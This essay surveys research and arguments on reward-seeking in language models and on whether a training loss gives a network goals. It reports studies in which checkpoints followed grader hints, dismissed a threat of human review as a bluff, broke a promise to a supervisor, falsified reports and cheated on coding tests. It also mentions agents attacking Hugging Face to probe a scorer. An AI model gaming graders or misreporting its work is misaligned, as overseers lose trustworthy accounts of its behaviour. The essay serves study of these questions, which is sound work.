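To check whether the model simply used any hint it was given, the researchers renamed the field that contained the hint. The model didn't follow hints labeled with words such as "cost" or "loss", but it increasingly followed those labeled "score" or "grade" as training progressed. The researchers also told the model that following the hint would be misaligned, and that a human would review its reasoning if it did so. The late checkpoint still sometimes followed the hint, and in some of these cases it dismissed the threat of review as a bluff in its reasoning.

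A model can also follow a score that played no part in its training. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) adapted simple grid games for language models. Each game has a visible reward and a hidden safety objective. Without any training on the games, leading models earned high visible rewards but did worse on the hidden objectives. The visible reward was part of the prompt, so these results may reflect how the models understood their instructions.

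### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Another weakness of testing with prompts is that a capable model may recognize a stated conflict between user and grader as an experiment and act accordingly, as GPT-5.5 did when it chose the user's preferred coding style. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore changed the models' beliefs by training instead of prompting. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

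One experiment trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and style guides. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewards single quotation marks in computer code, while users prefer double ones. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both sets described only what graders and users want, not how an AI model behaves, so the model had no behavior to imitate.

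The reversal is an important control. If the documents had mentioned only the grader, the model might have concluded that users want the same thing and followed the grader's preference to please them. An early version of the experiment ran into this problem. In the final version, the researchers measure how often each copy uses a feature f, such as single quotation marks, and calculate

Δ = logit R(grader wants f) − logit R(grader wants the opposite)

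where R is the rate of f in each copy's code and logit R is its log-odds. The other party always wants the reverse of what the grader wants. A positive Δ means that the model sides with the grader.

To validate the measure, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the measure identified the right party each time. On three other sets of tasks, it wrongly showed the user-pleasing model leaning slightly toward the grader. They attribute this to weak training of that model, partly because the original gpt-oss-120b already leaned toward the grader.

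They then applied the method to four checkpoints from the capabilities run of o3. For each checkpoint they trained 36 copies, covering three coding habits and every pairing of grader, users, leadership and a fictional European law. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, Δ rose during training for every pairing that included the grader and changed comparatively little for the others. This makes it unlikely that the later checkpoints had just become better at absorbing documents. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, but the results were mixed on the other two.

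Another experiment studied honesty instead of coding habits. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it couldn't finish its task without the tool. The table shows how often the model broke this promise in about 300 runs per condition.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
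|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

In each condition, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as wanting the opposite of what the grader wanted. The late checkpoint broke its promise in 87% of runs when it believed that its developers wanted honesty and its grader did not. A second task, which tempted the model to falsify reports, produced similar results.

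The comparison within each row is the stronger evidence. Both copies started from the same parameters and trained on matched documents, so the difference between them shows that beliefs about the grader changed the model's behavior. The comparison between rows is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning in general, because it comes from a single training run. None of the checkpoints had received safety training, so the percentages don't describe the released o3. A small difference would be hard to interpret, because it could mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that the documents didn't change its beliefs.

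### A general drive or a set of habits

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to hack coding tests. They measured how far each model's use of one coding habit shifted toward the grader's preference. Training on hackable tasks raised the average shift from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5. The invented documents never mentioned the hacks these models had learned, so Højmark and colleagues infer that the training instilled a broad tendency to satisfy the grader.

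*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a shorter account of the same work, stresses that reward hacking and reward-seeking don't imply each other. A model may skip difficult tests out of learned habit, without reasoning about rewards, and a reward-seeking model may behave well because it expects the grader to reward good behavior.

*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, by Yudelson and Ivanov, reaches a more limited conclusion about models trained from the same two starting points. They trained the models with reinforcement learning on varied, hackable coding tasks, without telling them that hacks existed. The models learned to cheat, and gpt-oss-120b often wrote "let's cheat" before doing so. Both also cheated more than the original models on tasks unlike those used in training.

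Yudelson and Ivanov found large gains on tasks that resembled training and small gains on many others. They would have expected fairly even gains wherever a model could game its score if the models had acquired a general drive for reward. In a maze task, the model could search the computer's files for the reward function and exploit it. It succeeded the few times it looked, but it often didn't look very hard. Their best guess is that the models learned a set of hacks and a tendency to use them. They also found almost no misbehavior beyond reward hacking, with scores near zero on six tests for behaviors such as sabotage.

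These findings are compatible because the experiments measure different things. The experiment with invented documents gave a model information about what the grader rewarded and tested whether the model used it. In the maze, the model had to find that information for itself. A model could readily do what it believes its grader rewards and still make little effort to find out what that is. Yudelson and Ivanov also acknowledge that their training may have been too short or too narrow, and that a slight penalty on long answers may have discouraged exploration.

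Outside such controlled tests, OpenAI agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the evaluation organization METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that the agents seemed to have done so mainly to understand how an evaluation's scorer worked.

None of these tests establishes why a model would want a grader's approval, and people disagree about whether reward hacking reveals such a motive. A model might value approval for its own sake, or use it to avoid changes to some other goal. Either kind of model would follow the grader in Højmark and colleagues' experiments. The two could behave differently if they believed that no grader could affect them any longer, because a model that used approval only as protection would then have no reason to seek it. The late o3 checkpoint would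 be hard to test this way, because it reasoned at such length about the real purpose of each test that *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* leaves the question open.

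## Arguments from the training loss to the network's goals, and to their absence

People often infer a network's goal from the loss it was trained on. They reason that training lowers L(θ), the network is the product of training, and so the network must be trying to lower L(θ).

Technical writing usually states the conclusion without the steps. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) says that "the goal of the model is to predict the next-token", and that the model achieves this by minimizing the conditional probability of that token. The text presumably means the negative logarithm of the probability, since minimizing the probability itself would make the predictions as bad as possible. *Artificial or Just Artful?* (2025), a paper on whether language models bend the rules when they write programs, attributes to the pretrained model an "implicit preference" for minimizing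 next-token loss. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text.

Both premises of the argument are roughly true. But once θ is fixed, L(θ) is a constant, and the finished network's outputs cannot change it. The argument can therefore reach a conclusion about the network's behavior only if the meaning of "loss" changes partway through.

### Four meanings of "loss"

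The AI researcher Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, distinguishes four uses of the word "loss". It can refer to the physical operations a computer carries out to score outputs during training. It can also refer to a mathematical function, such as L(θ), that one can prove theorems about. People also treat a loss function as the statement of a goal, for instance when they look for one that is "aligned with" writing good novels. Finally, they talk about loss as something an agent wants to keep low.

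The premise that training lowers L(θ) is about a mathematical function, which the training program estimates by physical computation, while the conclusion is about what an agent wants. Treating the loss as a statement of a goal makes it easy to infer the conclusion from the premise. Someone who says that cross-entropy "represents the goal of predicting text" has already attributed a goal to the training process, and it then seems natural for the network to adopt it. Turner recommends that people drop this usage and instead describe how they want the network to think, then explain why a particular loss would produce that kind of thinking.

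"Wanting a low loss" is also ambiguous. Turner distinguishes an agent that cares about the number stored in the computer from one that cares about making accurate predictions. Read literally, L(θ) suggests a third possibility, an agent that cares about the value of the function L at its parameters θ.

| What the network wants | What it would do if it had the means |
|---|---|
| A low L(θ) on the original training set | Edit its own parameters, or get someone to train it further |
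| A low number where the computer stores the loss | Overwrite the number |
| Accurate predictions of whatever text comes next | Steer toward text that is easy to predict |
| Nothing to do with loss, although it predicts well | None of these |

As long as a network can do nothing except predict, all four could reach the same training loss.

The desire for accurate predictions may seem the closest to what training encourages. In pretraining, however, the text is fixed in advance. The loss on one page is

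−Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

and each word xₜ comes from the page, whatever the model predicted. A prediction can't make the next word any easier. When the model generates text, it can, because its own output becomes its next input.

Suppose half the training texts continue with A at some point in a story, and half with B. After A, eight words are equally likely, so even the best prediction has a loss of log 8, or about 2.08. After B, the next word is certain and the loss is zero. A model with the goal of making accurate predictions while writing would always choose B. But the training loss at the choice between A and B is lowest, at about 0.69, when the model gives them equal probability. Giving B a probability of 0.99 would raise the average loss there to 2.31. Training therefore pushes the model away from favoring B, even though B would make its later predictions easier. A sufficiently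 strategic model with this goal could still give A and B equal probability during training and steer toward B afterward, and its training loss would be the same as that of a model without the goal.

### Low loss on new inputs

A researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) made a more careful argument in reply to Turner, one that includes no claim about the network's goals. If gradient descent selects networks that get a low loss across a broad range of training environments, there is some reason to expect those networks to get a low loss in other environments too.

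Testing a trained network on fresh inputs gives a bound on its error rate for inputs of the same kind. If it mislabels 2% of 10,000 fresh photographs, chosen at random from a large collection, then with 95% confidence its error rate on the whole collection is within 1.4 percentage points of 2%. This bound follows from Hoeffding's inequality and holds for any network, but it doesn't cover inputs from other sources. The CoinRun agents, for example, often missed the coin when it was placed somewhere new. Varied training data helps when it includes the differences that matter later.

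The ARC researcher's second reason to reason about loss is that gradient descent, given enough time, corrects behavior that gets a high loss. For bad behavior of this kind, one can therefore concentrate on cases where training gets stuck or where the harm comes before the correction. This argument is useful, but it applies only to behavior that occurs during training and that the loss penalizes.

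In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), an essay about reinforcement learning, Turner disputes a stronger inference that some people make: because training selects agents for high reward, it will produce agents that try to get reward. He replies that the same reasoning would predict that people try to maximize their genetic fitness, since evolution selected for it, and they generally don't. He adds that selection for reward is equally selection for whatever goes along with reward, such as reaching red objects when the goal is the only red one.

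Turner accepts that training might happen to produce agents that pursue reward, but he thinks the example of evolution is enough to show that the selection argument alone can't establish this.

The ARC researcher finds it plausible that gradient descent would find a system that reasons explicitly about getting a low loss, and also plausible that it would find one nobody could describe as pursuing goals. The researcher's disagreement with Turner is about method. Turner wants to predict a network's behavior from how individual updates change its internal computation, and the researcher asks for evidence that this gives better predictions about existing models.

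### Would a capable agent pursue reward?

Another argument is that a capable agent would work out where its rewards come from, and then try to get them even when they no longer matched what its designers wanted.

In 2022, Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne illustrated this with a box that displays how well the world is going as a number from 0 to 1. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as a reward. The agent's experience is consistent with its reward being either the number on the box or whatever number the camera sees. It can test which is true by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera.

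Suppose the box shows 0.6, holding up the paper reduces the agent's reward by 0.05, and the agent considers the two hypotheses equally likely. It then gives up 0.05 once for an even chance of gaining 0.4 at every later step. Cohen and his co-authors also assume, among other things, that the agent has no strong built-in bias toward the box hypothesis. The argument is good if the agent plans to maximize the reward it receives. But that is an assumption, and whether training produces agents that plan this way is disputed.

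Ajeya Cotra's argument from the same year starts with a model trained on human ratings of its work on many tasks. Raters sometimes make mistakes, so a model that gives them whatever they will rate highly does better than an honest one. Cotra calls this "playing the training game". If raters misjudge 20 of 1,000 answers in ways the model can predict, honest answers earn 980 points and answers chosen to please the raters earn 1,000. The model might value reward for its own sake, or it might want good ratings only because they help it achieve something else.

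The extra 20 points show which model scores best, but not that training will find it. Training can be very slow to reach the best solution when only a few examples separate it from a nearly equal one, as with the network that looked for coins and walls.

Turner rejects the assumption that an agent trained on rewards will make reward its aim. He points out that some learning algorithms force an agent toward distant rewards, such as a drug on the other side of the world. Value iteration, for example, uses a map of the environment and repeatedly passes the value of each state back to its neighbors. If a reward of 100 lies ten steps away and each step of delay multiplies its value by 0.9, it is worth about 35 now, while staying put for a reward of 1 per step is worth only 10. The agent therefore heads for the distant reward, even if it has never been there.

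Policy-gradient methods, the main subject of his essay, learn from the actions an agent has taken. If reaching the same reward requires ten particular moves, and the agent makes each with probability 0.1, it succeeds about once in ten billion attempts. In a million attempts, it has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding even once. The distant reward contributes to the expected reward, and so to L(θ), but it will almost certainly never affect an update.

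When a reward does arrive, the update strengthens whatever produced the action. Turner imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button each time the robot puts trash in a can. If the robot acts in response to the trash, training strengthens that response. Suppose the robot later learns that the button changes its behavior. If it cares about putting trash away, it has a reason not to press the button itself, because doing so would train it to press buttons and leave the trash on the floor.

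Turner's collaborator Quintin Pope remarks that the robot might still want control of the button, to stop anyone from changing its values. An observer who saw the robot seize the button couldn't tell whether it wanted the reward or was protecting some other goal.

### Networks that respond to reward

Critics of the essay object that a training method that doesn't plan can still produce a network that does. One of them describes a network that repeatedly chooses between two levers, one of which gives more reward. A simple network without memory learns to pull the left lever because it gave more reward in training. If the levers are then swapped, the network keeps pulling the left one.

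A network that receives its earlier choices and payouts as input can do better, if its training included many swaps. Suppose the good lever pays out 80% of the time and the bad one 20%, and there is a 1% chance that the levers have just swapped. A failed pull of the previously good lever is four times as likely if they have swapped. Three failures in a row therefore raise the odds of a swap from 1:99 to 64:99, and a fourth raises them to 256:99, ignoring any further swaps. The best policy is to change levers after the fourth failure. The second network can learn this policy through the same policy-gradient method that trained the first, and its parameters stay fixed while it adapts.

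The example shows that policy-gradient training can produce a network that works to increase reward at run time. Turner defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. The example doesn't settle whether the network meets this definition, because collecting payouts is the whole task in the lever game, so the network never faces that choice.

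Other systems have an estimate of reward built into them. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes several answers, a reward model (a network trained to predict human ratings) scores each one, and the system returns the answer with the highest score. The whole system searches for a high predicted reward each time it runs, even if the language model inside it doesn't have reward as a goal. AlphaGo's tree search likewise looks for moves with a high estimated chance of winning.

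Turner has since revised part of his argument. He had assumed that an agent would form other values before it learned about reward, much as people love their friends before they hear of dopamine. But language models are pretrained on much text about reward, and about AI systems that seek it, before reinforcement learning begins. Reasoning about reward can therefore influence a model's actions from the start of reinforcement learning, and training can strengthen that reasoning. He now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that standard reinforcement learning won't produce it spontaneously.

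Turner also objects that "reward hacking" refers both to exploiting a badly specified task, as when a model writes the expected answers into its code to pass a test, and to trying to increase the reward signal for its own sake. He cites an experiment in which Anthropic trained a model on increasingly serious ways of gaming its tasks, then gave it a chance to rewrite its own reward function. The model did so in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. This fits his view, although a model that wanted reward and expected to be caught might also have refrained.

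Højmark and colleagues' experiments are harder to reconcile with Turner's view. The late o3 checkpoint often did what it believed its grader rewarded, even when it believed its developers wanted the opposite. This behavior nearly fits his original definition of a reward optimizer. It would not count against his newer prediction, because only a system that interfered with the reward signal or deceived whatever assigns it would do so. That condition is narrower than his account of reward optimization, which includes choosing ordinary actions because they earn reward.

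The main disagreement is therefore about what a network learns first. Cotra expects a capable model to discover that pleasing the raters brings more reward, and training to reinforce this behavior. Turner expected the model to have other goals by then, which would make the behavior harder to reinforce. Pretraining weakens Turner's argument because the model already knows about graders, but it doesn't establish Cotra's, since a model can know about graders without acting to please them.

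### From the training loss to no goals at all

The loss belongs to training. The reverse argument is that the finished network therefore has no goals, since it only computes outputs from inputs.

The second step is invalid because it would also show that neither the cart controller nor a person has a goal. The controller only computes outputs from inputs, yet it compares 4,001 moves and picks the one that does best on an objective written into its program. A person has goals even though a brain only passes signals between cells.

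The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner call this kind of reasoning the Redescription Fallacy in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024). Critics commit it when they conclude that a system can't have some cognitive capacity because one can describe its operations in simpler terms, such as linear algebra or next-token prediction. By that reasoning, a piano couldn't produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers striking strings. The critic has to show that a system fitting the simpler description couldn't have the capacity.

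This is sometimes possible. For example, one can read the multiplying controller's whole program and see that it never compares two moves. The end of training provides no such evidence about a large network. A sceptic could instead cite Rajcic and Søgaard, who doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively, but their doubts don't depend on the difference between training and running.

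A trained network often doesn't pursue L(θ), but that doesn't show that it has no goals. The CoinRun agent didn't pursue the coin that earned its reward, but it still ran steadily to the right around obstacles.

Arguments for and against a network having a goal often both assume that the loss is the only goal it could have. This assumption comes up in *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel with one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Sutton suggested that language models have no goals, and Patel said that they have one, next-token prediction. Sutton answered, "That's not a goal. It doesn't change the world."

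Sutton's reason was that a model predicting tokens doesn't influence which tokens arrive. This is true of pretraining, as the choice between A and B showed. But when a model writes, it produces the tokens itself, and in a conversation they affect what the user types next. Sutton recognized this difference, since he said that a model's next token is an action and not a prediction of how the world will respond.

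Sutton also argued that language models make no real predictions about the world, because an unexpected reply wouldn't change them. Patel answered that a model can notice mid-solution that its approach to a math problem is wrong and start again. They were talking about different kinds of change, since a surprise leaves the parameters θ as they were but alters the text and activations that determine what the model does next. Patel then pointed to models trained by reinforcement learning to solve math problems, and Sutton allowed that a system can have the goal of finding a proof. His denial that language models have goals is strongest for models that have only been through pretraining.

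### "It only predicts the next token"

Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, quote the computer scientist Murray Shanahan as a proponent of the view they oppose. Shanahan considers it an "engineering fact" that next-token prediction is what a language model does, but he thinks this is enough to solve reasoning problems the model hasn't seen before. So someone can call a model a next-token predictor without belittling what it can do.

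The view is most plausible as a claim about how the model chooses words. Pretraining rewards a model for giving each continuation the probability it has in human writing, not for the effects of its words. A model trained this way would continue a salesman's speech persuasively because salesmen speak persuasively. It would not choose words for their effect on the customer, so any goal in the text would be the salesman's.

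Grzankowski and colleagues give two main replies. The first is that functions can change. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy because its makers later developed it as one. WD-40 was designed to displace water, but many people use it as a lubricant. Grzankowski and colleagues say it is still a water displacer, because its makers never developed the base product as a lubricant. Language models resemble Play-Doh, since companies train them further to answer questions and give advice.

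This reply is convincing about what language models are for, but Hubinger and colleagues would call that a system's purpose, not its goal. Concluding from the later training that a model *wants* to give good advice would repeat the original mistake of inferring a goal from a training loss.

Their second reply is that predicting tokens doesn't explain how models differ. Suppose one model answers questions about baseball and another gives baking advice. Both predict tokens, so to explain why the first knows about pitchers but does badly on whisking eggs, one needs to know what each has learned. The same applies to goals. If one model compares plans and another follows a fixed script, "it predicts the next token" describes both equally well.

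*Aren’t AIs just predicting the next token?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on the dangers of AI, argues that good prediction takes more than knowledge of words. To accurately predict a physics professor's answer to a student's new question in a transcript, a model has to work out what the professor would conclude, so it has to be able to do the physics. This is a good argument about what a model can do. A model that can predict a professor's plan needs some way of representing plans, but it might use that ability only to predict.

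The same page makes the stronger claim that training for pure prediction would probably lead a model to steer. The modest part of this claim is that a model would learn to direct its own attention to what matters for the prediction. The page also points out that acting on the world often helps one predict it, as when scientists run experiments. This second point needs further argument for a model trained on stored text, because the model's actions can't change the next word in the text. In reinforcement learning, a model's outputs do determine what it gets credit for, and the page gives the example of ChatGPT steering a dirty joke away from the swear word that would normally end it.

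Scott Alexander's essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026) argues that it confuses levels to infer what a network does internally from what it was trained to do. Evolution shaped people for survival and reproduction, yet people don't solve math problems by thinking about sex. Alexander adds that, on one theory in neuroscience, the brain learns largely by predicting its next sensations, but people doing arithmetic don't feel as if they are predicting anything. Training on prediction may likewise have shaped a network whose internal processes are about something other than prediction.

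In one of his examples, the task really is to predict a token. Researchers at Anthropic studied how the company's model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. They found that the model represents the number of characters in the line along curves in a six-dimensional space, and in effect rotates these curves to compare numbers. Training produced this mechanism because it lowers the loss. The mechanism deals with line lengths, and explaining how it works doesn't require supposing that it represents a loss.

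Alexander's essay is an effective reply to people who think "next-token predictor" describes how a model thinks. It is less useful for deciding whether a model has goals, since the mechanism it describes for finding line breaks doesn't need any.

Anthropic's *persona selection model* keeps part of the next-token view but allows for goals. Anthropic suggests that one can think of a language model as simulating a character, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how an AI assistant behaves. On this account, later training mainly refines the character. Anthropic leaves open whether this training also gives the model goals beyond producing plausible text, and expects that longer training might make models less like characters.

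If the Assistant is helping a user find a cheap flight, researchers may be able to predict its next step without knowing whether the goal belongs to the character or to the network. The difference matters if another prompt brings out a different character, because a goal that belonged to the network would persist. Researchers could look for such a goal by changing the character and keeping the situation the same.

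### Predicting behavior from the loss

The training loss can help predict what a network does even if the network doesn't pursue it. The ARC researcher who replied to Turner suggests predicting the language model GPT-3's behavior by first estimating what it knows and how well it can reason. The next step is to ask what the best next-token prediction on the training data would be for something with that knowledge and ability. The researcher says this usually works well, and it doesn't require assuming that GPT-3 cares about its predictions.

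*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) applies similar reasoning to language models' mistakes. People get back pain and love fatty foods because evolution shaped their ancestors for a different way of life. The paper looks for similar quirks in models trained to predict internet text and then used for other tasks. It predicts that a model will do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks with exactly one right answer, where probability should be irrelevant. It also predicts that the probability of the input will have a smaller effect.

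A shift cipher is such a task. It replaces each letter with the letter a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, so a shift of one turns "cat" into "dbu". GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words, and 13% when it was an unlikely one.

A network could make these mistakes without any goal. Suppose its decoding favors the correct answer over some wrong answer by 20 to 1. If the two are equally common as text, it gives the correct one a probability of about 95%. If the wrong answer is 100 times more common, the odds become 20 to 100 and the correct answer gets about 17%. Weighting answers by how common they are lowers the loss on ordinary text, because common phrases are usually the right prediction. The network also does this with ciphers because it uses the same parameters.

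OpenAI trained o1 to reason through problems as well as to predict text, which makes it a further test. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) found that o1 often did better than earlier models but, like them, was more accurate when the answer was more likely. Its accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. It also tended to write more tokens when the answer was unlikely, both on ciphers and on three other tasks, such as reversing a list of words.

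A model whose only goal was to answer correctly would have no reason to prefer likely answers, though unlikely ones could still be harder for it. The extra tokens o1 used on unlikely answers suggest that they were harder. The pretraining loss therefore helps to predict where o1 goes wrong, even though later training had a different objective. These results don't rule out that a model also has accurate prediction as a goal, since such a model might make the same mistakes.

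### Four questions about any claim of minimization

We can ask four questions about a claim that a network minimizes something: which quantity it minimizes, along which trajectory that quantity falls, which parameters stay fixed as it falls, and how a disturbance would affect it. The table applies these questions to some of the claims above.

| Claim | Quantity | Trajectory | Parameters | A disturbance that would test it |
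|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent minimizes the loss | L(θ) | Training | θ changes | Change the correct answers |
| The cart's controller minimizes its distance from the mark | Distance from the mark | The cart's motion | Gain k fixed | Shift the sensor or change the motor |
| A language model minimizes prediction error as it reads | Error on each new word | The page so far | θ fixed | Replace the earlier part of the page with unrelated text |
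| Best-of-n sampling maximizes predicted reward | The reward model's score | The list of candidate answers | Both networks fixed | Replace the reward model |
| A model seeks its grader's approval | The grade it expects | Its work on a task | θ fixed during the task | Change its beliefs about what the grader rewards |

In the last row, changing the model's beliefs by further training, as Højmark and colleagues did, produces copies with different parameters θ, but each copy's θ stays fixed while it runs.

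The suggestion that GPT-3 "reliably minimizes prediction error" could refer to L(θ) during training or to the error on each new word as the model reads. It could also mean that GPT-3 acts to keep its future errors low. In that case, the model should write B more often than human authors do in the earlier story, because B makes the next word easy to predict. If someone changed the story so that A made the next word easy to predict instead, the model should switch to A.
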